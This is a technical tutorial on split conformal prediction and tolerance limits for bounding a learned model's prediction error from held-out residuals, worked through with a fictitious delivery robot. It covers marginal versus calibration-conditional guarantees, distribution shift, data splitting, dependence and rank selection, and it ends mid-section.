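# Bounding a learned model's prediction error from held-out residuals, and what distribution shift does to the bound

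## What a bound from held-out residuals claims

An error bound from held-out residuals is a statistical statement about how large a learned model's errors will be on new data. Engineers run the finished model on examples not used to build it, record each error, and choose a value near the largest as a threshold that later errors should rarely exceed. The method works for any model, including neural networks, because it uses only the errors. It assumes nothing about the shape of their distribution, but it does assume that later data resemble the recorded data, and most problems with such bounds come from that assumption.

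Consider a delivery robot on wheels. A neural network receives a camera image, the robot's speed and the motor command, and predicts the robot's position a fifth of a second later. Once the network is finished, the engineers send the robot on 1,000 further runs, choose one step at random from each, and measure how far the actual position lay from the predicted one. Each of these 1,000 distances is a held-out residual: an error on an example that served neither to train nor to select the model. The 1,000 steps together form the calibration set. Say that the residuals average 1.5 cm, that the largest is 11 cm, and that the engineers arrive at a threshold q of 4 cm. (The robot and its figures are fictitious.)

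### Training errors and average errors

The training data would supply many more errors than these 1,000, but a flexible network fits part of the noise in the steps it learns from, so its errors on those steps are smaller than its errors elsewhere. Barber, in *Quantifying Predictive Uncertainty Without Distributional Assumptions Via Conformal Prediction*, notes that a new error can be far larger than the average training error even when both come from the same distribution. The standard remedy in her tutorial is to fit the model on one half of the data and compute residuals on the other half. Selecting a model by its held-out residuals causes a similar bias. If the engineers had compared fifty networks on the 1,000 steps and kept the best, part of its lead would be due to luck on those particular steps.

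The average of held-out residuals is a poor guide to large errors. Hult, Zachariah and Stoice (2022), in *Diagnostic Tool for Out-of-Sample Model Evaluation*, fitted a model of house prices to 15,000 California blocks from the 1990 census and measured its errors on 150 other blocks. The mean error was about $35,000, but the bound that a new error would exceed with a probability of at most 10% was about $80,000.

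### The claim and its two probabilities

For the robot, the full claim reads: with 99% confidence, at most 5% of future errors exceed 4 cm. In general terms, with confidence 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the threshold q has an exceedance rate of at most α. In symbols, with R for the error on a new example:

P( P(R > q | calibration set) ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability is the exceedance rate. The 1,000 residuals, and therefore q, are held fixed, and only the new step varies. For the threshold of 4 cm, this rate is a fixed but unknown number. The outer probability is over possible calibration sets. Another 1,000 runs would have given a different threshold, perhaps 3.7 cm, with a different exceedance rate. If a hundred teams each collected 1,000 residuals and followed the same procedure, on average at most one would get a threshold that more than 5% of errors exceed, and that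 team could not tell from its own residuals that this had happened.

"Future errors" here means errors over the long run. Even if the exceedance rate is exactly 5%, the next 100 independent steps will contain ten or more exceedances about 3% of the time. A bound for a small batch therefore needs a larger threshold to allow for this chance variation. In the housing example, Hult and colleagues could bound 80% of the next 30 errors by $70,000 with 90% confidence, while $60,000 was enough for an unlimited number of future errors. The $60,000 bound is an example of the two-probability claim, with α at 20% and δ at 10%.

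The notation varies between papers, which often causes misreading. Hult and colleagues write α for what is δ here, and some robotics papers write δ for the exceedance rate.

### Four other claims

A worst-case bound would state that no error ever exceeds some figure, say 20 cm. A thousand residuals cannot support that. Suppose that once in 10,000 steps the robot hits a patch of oil and slides 40 cm. The chance that the calibration set contains no such step is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90%. The claim about 4 cm can still be true, because it allows 5% of errors to exceed 4 cm by any amount. A bound over a whole region needs an assumption about what happens between the data points. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) uses a Lipschitz constant, a cap on how fast the model's error can change between neighbouring states. The error must then be small near any state where it is known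 to be small. The resulting guarantee holds for all time if the estimate of the constant is valid.

A bound on the mean error only weakly limits how often large errors occur. A network that errs by 1.5 cm at every step has the same mean error as one that errs by 1 cm on 98% of steps and by 26 cm on the rest, but a planner that leaves a 4 cm margin would hit the wall only with the second. If only the mean is known, Markov's inequality guarantees that at most a fraction 1.5/q of the errors exceed q cm, and q has to be 30 cm to bring that fraction down to 5%.

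The marginal guarantee is the easiest to mistake for the two-probability claim. It holds the exceedance rate to at most α on average over the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn. Bian and Barber (2022), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, describe an extreme case in which, for 5% of data sets, a procedure gives a bound that every future error exceeds, and for the other 95% it gives a bound that none exceeds. The average rate is 5%, so the marginal guarantee holds, but one team in twenty has a worthless bound. Bian and Barber prove that, for some methods that reuse the training data, this case cannot be ruled out without further assumptions. Thresholds from independent held-out residuals cannot fail this badly, but a milder version of the problem remains. With 1,000 residuals and a threshold that meets only the marginal guarantee at 5%,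 the actual rate is above 5% for nearly half of all calibration sets, usually by less than one percentage point.

The two-probability claim is a calibration-conditional guarantee, because it concerns the threshold that the engineers actually have. Papers also call it "training-conditional" or "PAC" ("probably approximately correct"). Not every robotics paper gives this guarantee. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) states that all its probabilities range over the calibration data and the new case together, so its guarantee is an average over calibration sets. An average that includes other teams' calibration sets gives little assurance to a team that calibrates once and then runs the robot for a year on the same threshold.

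Neither guarantee applies to a particular input. Suppose that 3% of the robot's steps cross a wet ramp, and that the robot slides more than 4 cm beyond the prediction on every one of them but almost never does so elsewhere. The exceedance rate is about 3% and the claim is true, even though an error above 4 cm is certain when the robot is on the ramp. Marques and Berenson (2026) note in *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* that the usual guarantee for predictions of a robot's next state is an average over calibration data and test cases and does not cover a specific transition. When inputs vary continuously, no method can give a useful guarantee for each input without further assumptions.

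### Which future errors the claim covers

All of this assumes that new steps come from the same source as the old ones. The usual minimal form of this assumption is exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the calibration and new examples does not depend on their order. If someone wrote the 1,000 calibration steps and one new step on cards and shuffled them, nobody could identify the new card better than by guessing. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are steps that the engineers draw at random, without replacement, from a fixed stock of runs. Successive steps of a single run generally are not, because a wheel that slips at one step tends to slip at the next, so the joint distribution depends on the order.

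Exchangeability is enough for the marginal guarantee. For the calibration-conditional guarantee, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, require independent draws from one distribution, because the quantiles of residuals that are only exchangeable need not settle near the true quantiles. For example, if the engineers had picked one day at random and drawn all the robot's steps from that day, both old and new, the steps could be exchangeable, but the 1,000 residuals would reflect only that day's floors and weather.

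The condition concerns only the calibration and deployment data, so the training data may come from a different distribution. Marques and Berenson give the example of a car model tuned for normal roads and then used on ice. The model may predict poorly on ice, but if the calibration set contains ice in the same proportion as the car will encounter it, poor predictions make the threshold larger and leave it valid.

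Distribution shift means that the deployment data follow a different distribution from the calibration data. There are two basic kinds, which can occur together. Under covariate shift, the frequency of the inputs changes but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. For example, the robot might move to a building where 30% of its steps cross wet ramps, instead of 3%. The camera shows the ramps, and the robot slides on any given ramp as it did before, but the share of prediction errors above the 4 cm threshold rises from about 3% to about 30%.

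Hult and colleagues simulated a milder case. They fitted a quadratic curve to data from a cubic relationship, then shifted and widened the input distribution without changing the relationship. The error limit at the 5% level nearly doubled. The factor of two is rough, because with only 30 calibration points in each condition the limit is the largest of the 30 errors. But one would expect an increase from a curve that fits well only where its training data lay.

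Under conditional shift, the relation between input and outcome changes. For example, once the robot's tyres wear smooth, the same image, speed and command lead to a different position. A log of the inputs would look the same as before, so only new measurements of the error can reveal the change. Marques and Berenson rule out this kind of shift by assuming that ice is equally slippery on every map.

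The kind of shift a change produces depends on the model's inputs. Without the camera, the move to the wetter building becomes a conditional shift, because the same speed and command lead to a slide more often than before.

### From tolerance limits to learned models

The two-probability claim is older than machine learning. Bian and Barber trace it to papers by Samuel Wilks in 1941 and Abraham Wald in 1943 on "tolerance limits", which are computed from a sample and contain at least a stated proportion of a population with a stated confidence. An engineer who has tested only a few cars of a model needs such a limit to choose a fuel tank that will take 99% of that model's cars 400 miles. The distinction between the two guarantees is also old. Proschan's comparison of such intervals, now in the archive of the American standards institute NIST, separated intervals that contain a given proportion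 "on the average" from those that contain at least that proportion with a stated frequency.

Conformal prediction began separately. In 1998, Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik published a method for attaching a measure of confidence to a classifier's output. Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the general theory in a 2005 book. The relevant variant here, split conformal prediction, fits the model on one part of the data and takes the threshold from the ordered residuals on another. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues with first describing it in 2002.

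In 2012 Vovk proved a calibration-conditional guarantee for split conformal prediction, the same kind of guarantee that Wilks gave for tolerance limits. The thesis *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) works out the connection in detail. Classical tolerance limits concern a single measured quantity, while split conformal prediction applies the same reasoning to the residuals of a model that predicts from an input.

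Roboticists now apply this method to models far more complicated than a regression curve. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) train a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a short vector and predicts how an action will change that vector. They compute its one-step errors on held-out transitions and pass the resulting error bound to a planner, which keeps a corresponding distance from unsafe states. Their guarantee assumes that the errors made while the planner is steering are exchangeable with the calibration errors. This is a substantial assumption because the planner chooses the actions and may favour situations that were rare in the calibration data. Nath and colleagues collect their calibration transitions from randomised runs with varied starting points and goals, and confine the planner to the region where those transitions lie. Both measures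 make the assumption more plausible, but they do not prove that it holds.

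## Choosing the error measure and the held-out data

Before computing a threshold, the robot's engineers chose to measure each error as a distance in centimetres and to take one step from each of 1,000 separate runs. The error measure determines how wide the bound is for each prediction, and whether the guarantee holds depends on how the engineers collected the steps.

### Four ways to score an error

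Write f(x) for the model's prediction at input x, and y for the actual outcome. If the outcome is a single number, the simplest residual is the absolute error:

s(x, y) = |y − f(x)|

With a threshold q, the bound for a new input is the interval f(x) ± q, which has the same width everywhere.

If the outcome is a vector, such as a position on the floor, the residual can be a norm of the error vector. The Euclidean distance ‖y − f(x)‖ gives a disc of radius q around the predicted position. The largest coordinate error, maxⱼ |yⱼ − fⱼ(x)|, gives a square, or a box in higher dimensions. A step that ends 3 cm too far forward and 4 cm too far left has a Euclidean error of 5 cm and a largest coordinate error of 4 cm. If the vector mixes units, such as centimetres of position and degrees of heading, a plain norm counts one degree as much as one centimetre. It then makes sense to divide each coordinate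 by the typical size of its error, estimated on data outside the calibration set.

The scaled residual divides the error by a predicted spread σ(x), an estimate of how large the error usually is at input x:

s(x, y) = |y − f(x)| / σ(x)

The bound becomes f(x) ± q·σ(x), which is wide where the spread model predicts large errors and narrow elsewhere. The spread can be a standard deviation or, as Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues (2022) note in *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data*, a mean absolute deviation. σ(x) need not be accurate. If it is half as large as it should be everywhere, q doubles and the bound is unchanged, but if it is too small only on ramps, the bound will be too narrow there. A σ(x) close to zero at a few inputs produces very large scores, which can inflate q for every other input. Adding a small constant to σ(x) prevents this.

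The fourth measure starts from a predicted interval. A model estimates a lower quantile l(x) and an upper quantile u(x), for instance the values below which 5% and 95% of the outcomes at x should fall. The residual is the signed distance outside that interval:

s(x, y) = max{ l(x) − y, y − u(x) }

The score is positive if y lies outside the interval and negative if y lies inside. The bound is [l(x) − q, u(x) + q], so a negative q shrinks the original interval. Romano and colleagues introduced this method in 2019 as conformalized quantile regression (CQR). *Leveraging Error Patterns to Correct Prediction Intervals* (Bonnier, 2023) adapts it to an already trained model by fitting the quantiles to the signed errors y − f(x) instead of to y. Where the model regularly predicts too low, the bound extends further above the prediction than below it.

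### The same nine steps under three measures

This example uses nine invented held-out steps and only the error along the direction of travel, in centimetres. The error is positive if the robot went further than predicted. On dry floor the errors are −1.1, −0.8, −0.5, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. On a wet ramp they are 2.5, 4.8 and 6.0. A spread model fitted on other data predicts a spread of 0.5 cm on dry floor and 3 cm on the ramp. A quantile model, also fitted on other data, predicts errors between −1 and 1 cm on dry floor and between 2 and 5.5 cm on the ramp. The threshold for each measure is the largest of its nine residuals.

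| Error measure | Threshold | Bound on the error, dry floor | Bound on the error, wet ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 6.0 cm | −6.0 to 6.0 cm | −6.0 to 6.0 cm |
| Error divided by predicted spread | 2.2 | −1.1 to 1.1 cm | −6.6 to 6.6 cm |
| Signed distance outside predicted interval | 0.5 cm | −1.5 to 1.5 cm | 1.5 to 6.0 cm |

On dry floor, the absolute error gives a bound more than five times as wide as the scaled error does. On the ramp, the quantile measure gives by far the narrowest bound, because it is the only measure that accounts for the robot always sliding forwards there.

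Yet all three bounds have the same guarantee. Averaged over calibration sets, the error on a new step exceeds each bound with a probability of 10%. If the tenth step comes from the same source as the nine, its residual is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks (ties aside), so it has one chance in ten of being the largest. This argument uses only the order of the residuals, so it works for any formula chosen without using these nine steps. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the marginal guarantee for this general case, and Bonnier's experiments agree with it. With a target of 90%, average coverage on his "house" data was 90.4% with quantiles fitted to the outcome and 89.8% with quantiles fitted to the residuals.

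The measures differ in where the exceedances fall. Under the absolute error, almost all of them will be on the ramp, so if a third of all steps cross the ramp, an overall exceedance rate of 10% means a rate of about 30% there.

Engineers can also design an error measure for a particular situation. One exercise in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues uses two predictions, f₁(x) and f₂(x), and measures the error as the distance from y to the nearer one. When q is small, the bound is two separate intervals, which would suit a wheel that either grips or slides.

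### Training, selection and calibration data

The data need at least three separate parts, because the calibration set must not be used to choose anything. The training set is for fitting the model. The selection set is for every later choice: which of several networks to keep, when to stop training, which error measure to use, and how to fit σ(x) or the quantiles. The calibration set is only for computing the residuals that determine the threshold.

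Bonnier, for example, splits the data into three parts. He fits the model on the first, computes its signed errors on the second and fits the quantile models to them, and computes the scores on the third. In his proof, he treats the model and the quantile models as fixed, so the calibration scores and the new score are exchangeable. Fitting σ(x) to the training errors instead would not break the guarantee. But training errors often understate the errors on new data by amounts that vary across inputs, so σ(x) would be a poor guide to where the model errs.

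Using the calibration set to make the choice breaks the coverage guarantee. *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (Liang, Zhu and Barber, 2024) studies the common case in which someone picks the model with the narrowest bounds on a held-out set and then calibrates it on the same set. The resulting bounds contain the true value less often than promised, because the chosen model's bounds were narrowest partly by chance.

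Suppose the engineers compare fifty equally good networks, set each one's threshold at the 951st smallest of its 1,000 residuals, and keep the network with the smallest threshold. The exceedance rate averages 5% for a network chosen beforehand, but about 6.7% for the one they keep if the networks' errors are unrelated. Networks tested on the same steps usually make similar errors, so the real selection bias would be smaller. The engineers can avoid it by calibrating the chosen network on fresh data, or account for the choice among K candidates by using a stricter δ.

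Tuning the error measure can do far more damage, because a spread model may have thousands of parameters. Such a model could memorise the error at every calibration step and, for a new step, return the error at the most similar calibration step. Every calibration score would then be exactly 1, and so would the threshold. A new error exceeds that of its nearest neighbour about half the time, so a claimed failure rate of 5% would be near 50%.

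*Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) points out that the guarantee no longer holds if a practitioner finds the bound too wide and then changes the target α to accept lower coverage. As remedies, it discusses choosing α on a separate part of the data and using confidence limits that hold for all levels at once. The same problem arises if engineers delete apparent outliers after looking at the calibration residuals, or if they retrain the network because a 4 cm bound was too wide and then calibrate again on the same 1,000 steps.

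Splitting the data leaves fewer examples for both training and calibration. A small training set gives a worse model and wider bounds, and a small calibration set gives an unstable threshold. Cross-validation uses every example for both fitting and scoring, but the guarantee weakens. Bonnier cites a guaranteed coverage of only 1 − 2α for CV+, which allows an exceedance rate of 10% when the target is 5%. His own cross-validated version has no guarantee. Liang and colleagues offer methods that use one hold-out set for both selection and calibration and remain valid for finite samples. These methods are worth considering when examples are hard to collect. For a robot that can make more runs, a separate calibration set is easier to defend.

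### Why consecutive steps count for less

Suppose the engineers had sent the robot on only ten runs and kept 100 consecutive steps from each. They would again have 1,000 residuals, but a single slippery run would contribute 100 large errors.

*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) works out the extreme case, in which all residuals from one run are practically identical. With b runs of m residuals each, the k-th smallest residual is the j-th smallest of the b run values, where j is k/m rounded up. Across calibration sets, the coverage of that threshold follows a beta distribution with parameters j and b + 1 − j.

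If every step in a run has the same residual, then for ten runs of 100 steps the 951st smallest residual is that of the worst run. A new run is as likely as any of the ten to be the worst of all eleven, so the exceedance rate averages 1/11, or 9.1%, instead of 5%. It is above 10% for 35% of calibration sets. With 1,000 independent residuals, the rate is between about 3.7% and 6.4% for 95% of calibration sets. Residuals within a real run are not identical, so ten real runs fall somewhere between these two cases.

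Statisticians have proved more for long recordings whose dependence fades with time. They assume that the series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not depend on when the recording starts. The mixing coefficient β(τ) measures the dependence between the past and the future when a gap of τ steps separates them. It is the largest difference between the probability of any event under their actual joint distribution and its probability if the two were independent. If β(τ) falls to zero as the gap grows, the series is β-mixing. Oliveira and colleagues list many standard time-series models with this property.

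Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, prove that on such data the average coverage of the ordinary threshold falls short of 1 − α by at most

min over τ of [ (τ + L)/(n − L + 1) + 2β(τ) ]

Here n is the length of the calibration recording, and L is the number of past steps that the model uses as input. The first term grows with the gap τ and the second shrinks, so an intermediate τ gives the smallest bound. For 1,000 consecutive steps, a model without memory (L = 0), and a dependence that fades as β(τ) = 0.8^τ, the minimum is at τ = 27, and the loss is at most 3.2 percentage points. If the intended exceedance rate is 5%, the actual rate is then at most 8.2% on average. The bound can be improved only to a limited extent, since Barber and Pananjady construct series whose loss is about a quarter of it. If the training data come from an earlier stretch of the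 same recording, the loss can be somewhat larger, because the model is then statistically dependent on the first calibration steps.

Their simulation suggests the same pattern. Each error was the sum of the current random shock and the t shocks before it, so nearby errors shared most of their shocks. With a 90% target and a million trials per setting, coverage reached the target only when t = 0, and the shortfall looked roughly proportional to t/n. Oliveira and colleagues had earlier proved a coverage guarantee with a penalty that shrinks only with the square root of τ/n, which did not explain such small losses.

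These results concern the average over calibration sets. A calibration-conditional guarantee also depends on how much the realised coverage varies around that average, and dependence has a larger effect there. Ramos and colleagues give the variance for large n as

[ α(1 − α) + 2(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …) ] / n

where cⱼ is the covariance between "this error is within the threshold" and the same event j steps later. If the corresponding correlation is 0.8^j, the variance is nine times as large as for independent residuals. The standard deviation of the exceedance rate rises from 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points, and the 1,000 steps are worth about 110 independent ones.

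For the steps immediately after calibration, the effect can be even stronger. Ramos and colleagues simulated scores that follow a standard normal distribution, each equal to a times the previous score plus fresh noise, with 50 calibration scores and a target of 90%. As a increased, the coverage of the next score varied more and fell below 85% more often, because the next score depends more on the last calibration score. With a = 0.9 and the threshold at the true 90% point, 1.28, their formula gives the next score a probability above 99% of staying within the threshold if the last calibration score was 0, but only 62% if it was 1.28. In the second case, the probability is back to 88% twenty-five steps later.

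Oliveira and colleagues prove a statement with both probabilities for β-mixing data, but it needs long recordings. For 1,000 steps, β(τ) = 0.8^τ and 99% confidence, their formula allows a coverage loss of more than 60 percentage points. The formula also requires a value for β(τ), which engineers rarely know.

Taking one step from each of many independent runs avoids the problem, and so does scoring each whole run with one number. With only ten runs, both approaches leave ten residuals, which is too few for a 5% claim because a new residual would exceed the largest of the ten 9.1% of the time on average. Shuffling the 1,000 steps before splitting them makes the problem worse, because nearly identical camera images end up in both the training and the calibration data. The calibration residuals then understate the model's error almost as much as training errors do.

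### Splitting by machine, site, patient or run

The right unit for the split is whatever will be new in deployment. If the same robot will make new runs in the same building, all data from a run should stay in one part of the split. If the manufacturer will sell the robot to other customers, all data from a building should stay together, as should all data from a robot if individual machines differ. A model that predicts blood pressure for new patients needs calibration patients whose data were not used in training or model selection. Otherwise the model can learn each patient's usual level, and its residuals on those patients will be smaller than on new ones. If the model will serve the same patients later, their earlier records may remain in training, and the calibration data should come from a later period.

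The unit also determines how much data the engineers have. Suppose they hold out 20 buildings with 50 independent runs in each. They have 1,000 residuals for a claim about further runs in those 20 buildings, in the same proportions. For a claim about new buildings, the effective number is between 20 and 1,000, and it is close to 20 if floors vary much more between buildings than within them. The buildings must also resemble a random sample of those the robot will run in, so 20 offices would provide little evidence about its error in a hospital.

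Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, recommend splitting calibration data by deployment unit. They tested twelve methods on seven engineering data sets with a target coverage of 95%. On random splits, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of test points on every data set. For the eleven methods that always return an interval, mean coverage fell to between 40% and 75% when the test data came from beyond the training range or from another regime, such as a turbofan fault absent from the training data. These tests were deliberately severe, so the drop does not measure the benefit of splitting by unit, but it does show that good coverage on a random split is little evidence of good coverage under new conditions.

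The same applies to the selection data. Lawal and colleagues tuned every method on data from the original conditions. Improvements on those validation data predicted improvements on random splits, but their rank correlation with improvements under the severe shifts was only 0.04. Engineers who expect to apply a network to new buildings should therefore choose between networks using buildings absent from training, then calibrate the chosen network on buildings used for neither training nor selection.

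## Setting the threshold by rank

Once the engineers have 1,000 independent residuals, they sort them from smallest to largest and choose one as the threshold. The choice depends on the claim they want to make, and they can find the right residual by counting, whatever the model or error distribution.

### Why the marginal guarantee needs rank 951

Write qᵣ for the r-th smallest of the n residuals, and suppose for now that no two residuals are equal. The n values divide the number line into n + 1 gaps: one below the smallest residual, one above the largest, and n − 1 in between. If the new residual is exchangeable with the old ones, it is equally likely to fall into any of these gaps. It stays within qᵣ if it falls into one of the lowest r, so

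P(new residual ≤ qᵣ) = r/(n + 1)

The marginal guarantee requires this probability to be at least 1 − α. The smallest rank that achieves it is

r = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 1,000 residuals and α = 0.05, the product is 950.95 and the rank is 951. Fifty of the 1,001 gaps lie above that residual, so the exceedance rate averages 4.995%. Rounding up never adds more than 1/(n + 1) to the coverage, so the threshold is hardly higher than it needs to be.

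The formula contains n + 1 because the ranking includes the new residual as well as the n calibration residuals. Exactly 5% of the robot's 1,000 calibration residuals lie above the 950th, but its exceedance rate averages 51/1,001, or 5.09%. The difference hardly matters with 1,000 residuals, but with 20, the 19th has 5% of the residuals above it and an average exceedance rate of 2/21, or 9.5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that using n + 1 is equivalent to lowering the target share of calibration residuals above the threshold from α to α − (1 − α)/n. For the robot, this share is 4.905%, which allows 49 residuals above the threshold.

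With 18 residuals and α = 0.05, the formula gives rank 19, which does not exist. By convention, the threshold is then set to infinity, so the guarantee still holds but excludes no error, however large. Using the largest residual instead would give a finite bound, but new errors would exceed it at an average rate of 1/19, or 5.3%, which is above the 5% target. A finite threshold that meets the target needs n ≥ (1 − α)/α, which means at least 19 residuals for a 5% rate and 99 for a 1% rate.

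### The distribution of the coverage

The average coverage gives little information about the coverage of the one threshold the engineers will use. If the residuals are independent, a change of scale gives the full distribution of that threshold's coverage.

Let F(s) be the probability that a new error is at most s, so the threshold qᵣ has coverage F(qᵣ). If the error distribution is continuous, applying F to the residuals gives numbers that are uniform between 0 and 1, because a proportion t of all errors lies at or below the point where F reaches t. F also keeps the residuals in order, so the coverage of qᵣ is the r-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers. This holds for any model and any continuous error distribution.

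That number is at most t exactly when at least r of the n uniform numbers are at most t. Each of them is at most t with probability t, so

P(coverage ≤ t) = P(Bin(n, t) ≥ r)

where Bin(n, t) is the number of successes in n independent trials with success probability t. This is the distribution function of the beta distribution with parameters r and n + 1 − r, written Beta(r, n + 1 − r). Its density at t is

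n! / [(r − 1)! (n − r)!] · t^(r−1) · (1 − t)^(n−r)

which is the density for one uniform number at t, r − 1 below it and n − r above it. The mean is r/(n + 1), the same figure that the gaps gave. The variance is r(n + 1 − r) / [(n + 1)²(n + 2)], so the standard deviation shrinks roughly with the square root of n.

With a small calibration set, coverage depends a lot on chance. Ramos and colleagues take 30 residuals and a target coverage of 90%, so the rank is 28 and the coverage follows Beta(28, 3). Coverage then falls below 90% with a probability of 0.41, below 85% with a probability of about 0.15, and below 80% with a probability of about 0.04, even though the marginal guarantee holds.

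The beta distribution can also be used to calculate how many residuals to collect. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques F., 2023) tabulates the smallest calibration sets that keep long-run coverage close to its target. For a target of 95%, it takes 1,806 residuals to stay within one percentage point with 95% probability, and 7,278 to stay within half a point. Halving the tolerance takes about four times the data. With the robot's 1,000 residuals, coverage stays within one point with a probability of about 85%. This criterion also counts too much coverage as a failure, which makes sense for someone who wants intervals of the right width, but for a safety bound only too little coverage matters.

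### Choosing the rank for a stated confidence

A calibration-conditional guarantee needs a rank at which a shortfall is rare. Let q* be the value that exactly a proportion α of all errors exceeds. The engineers do not know q*, but their threshold qᵣ is too low only if it lies below q*, and in that case at most n − r of their residuals can exceed q*. The number of residuals above q* follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability α. The right rank is therefore the smallest r for which

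P(Bin(n, α) ≤ n − r) ≤ δ

For n = 1,000 and α = δ = 0.05, about 50 residuals should exceed q*. The probability that 38 or fewer do is 4.3%, while the probability that 39 or fewer do is 6.0%, which is above δ. The rank is therefore 1,000 − 38 = 962. The table gives the corresponding figures for other confidence levels, with α fixed at 5%.

| Guarantee | Rank | Residuals above the threshold | Average exceedance rate | Chance that the rate is above 5% |
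|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 951 | 49 | 5.0% | 48% |
| 95% confidence | 962 | 38 | 3.9% | 4.3% |
| 99% confidence | 966 | 34 | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| 99.9999% confidence | 980 | 20 | 2.1% | less than one in a million |

The robot's claim about 4 cm carries 99% confidence, so no more than 34 of the 1,000 residuals may be larger than 4 cm.

Engineers whose software offers only the marginal guarantee can get the same thresholds by entering a stricter target. With 1,000 residuals, the ordinary formula gives rank 962 for a target of 3.9%. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the calibration-conditional method as split conformal prediction with a reduced α, and note that the necessary reduction shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

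Deriving the marginal claim from the calibration-conditional one loses more than the reverse. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* shows that any procedure whose exceedance rate is at most α with confidence 1 − δ also has an average rate of at most α + δ − αδ. With both at 5%, that is 9.75%. The bound is this high because it also covers procedures that fail as completely as Bian and Barber's example. For a threshold at rank 962, the average rate is only 3.9%.

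High confidence requires little extra data. Mirasierra, Mammarella and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction error quantification through probabilistic scaling*, use the same binomial condition and point out that the sample size grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so a δ of one in a million is practical. (They count ranks from the top, so the 962nd smallest residual is their 39th largest.) In the table, going from 95% to 99.9999% confidence moves the threshold up by 18 residuals. But δ covers only the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample. The chance that the runs were not independent, or that the floor surface has changed since, is much larger than one in a million, and no choice of rank reduces it.

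Mirasierra and colleagues also give a rule that needs no binomial table. It uses at least (7.47/α)·ln(1/δ) samples and sets the bound at the residual whose rank from the top is αn/2, rounded down. In their simulated example, with α = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this means 2,065 samples and the 51st largest residual. The exact binomial condition would have allowed the 60th largest, which gives a somewhat lower bound. Since any statistics package computes the binomial tail, there is little reason to use the simpler rule. Hoeffding's inequality and similar formulas also simplify the calculation but give a looser bound.

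### When the threshold is fixed in advance

Sometimes the threshold comes from the building and not from the data. Suppose the corridors leave the robot a margin of 5 cm, and 20 of the 1,000 residuals turn out to be larger. The number of exceedances is then binomial, with the unknown exceedance rate as its probability. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit is the rate p at which a count this low or lower would have a probability of only δ:

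P(Bin(n, p) ≤ 20) = δ

The engineers observed a rate of 2.0%. With δ = 0.05, they can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most about 2.9%.

This is the calculation used to choose rank 962, solved for a different unknown. If exactly 38 residuals exceed a fixed margin, the Clopper–Pearson limit is 4.95%, just under the 5% that the rank was chosen to guarantee. The engineers must have chosen the margin before looking at the residuals, because otherwise the selection problem applies again.

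### Using the largest residual

With few data, the only candidate may be the largest residual. Setting r = n leaves one term of the binomial sum, the probability that none of the residuals exceeds q*:

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For 95% confidence, this gives 58.4 for α = 0.05 and 298.1 for α = 0.01, so the engineers need 59 or 299 examples. For 99% confidence, they need 90 or 459. With fewer examples, even the largest residual can't support the claim. Mirasierra and colleagues quote a common simplification, n ≥ (1/α)·ln(1/δ), which gives 60 and 300 for 95% confidence.

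These minimum sizes are about three times the 19 and 99 needed for the marginal guarantee. With so few examples, the bound has to be the largest residual, so a single outlier can set it. If someone bumps the robot during one of the 59 runs and the error is 30 cm, the bound is 30 cm, and deleting that run afterwards would void the guarantee. Engineers who expect such accidents can plan in advance to use the second-largest residual as the bound, which takes 93 examples for α = δ = 0.05, or the third-largest, which takes 124.

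With more data, the largest residual serves as a bound for a lower exceedance rate. The largest of the robot's 1,000 residuals is 11 cm, and solving (1 − α)^1000 = 0.05 for α gives 0.3%, so the engineers can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of errors exceed 11 cm. If they can accept a 5% rate, 11 cm is a looser bound than they need, and the largest residual would get looser still with more runs. Mirasierra and colleagues make this point for normally distributed errors, whose largest value tends to keep growing with the sample, while a residual at a fixed proportion of the ranking converges.

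### Tied residuals

Suppose the tracking system rounds every distance to a whole centimetre, and 70 of the 1,000 residuals, at ranks 900 to 969, are recorded as 4 cm. The 951st residual is then 4 cm, but only 31 residuals are larger, so the exceedance rate will be around 3% instead of 5%. A threshold of 3 cm would be too low, because 101 residuals exceed it. Ties make the bound conservative here, and the guarantee still holds.

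This holds in general. If equal residuals are placed in random order, the new residual is again equally likely to take any rank, so the counting argument applies to the ranks. This ordering can count a new residual as beyond the threshold when the two are equal, but it never counts a residual beyond the threshold as within it. Hult and colleagues use this argument for a single new error. For the calibration-conditional guarantee, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, with ties, the coverage is no more likely to fall below any given level than under the beta distribution. The ranks in the table therefore remain safe.

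Without ties, average coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1), but ties remove this limit. The excess can then be as large as the expected share of residuals equal to the threshold, which is several percentage points for the rounded distances. Measuring the distances more finely would remove most of this excess.

All of this depends on counting an error equal to the threshold as covered. If a planner assumes that the error is strictly less than 4 cm, the 70 residuals equal to 4 cm count as violations, and the violation rate is around 10%.

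### A limited number of future predictions

The observed share of m new errors that exceed the threshold varies both because the threshold may be somewhat too low or too high and because the new errors are a limited random sample.

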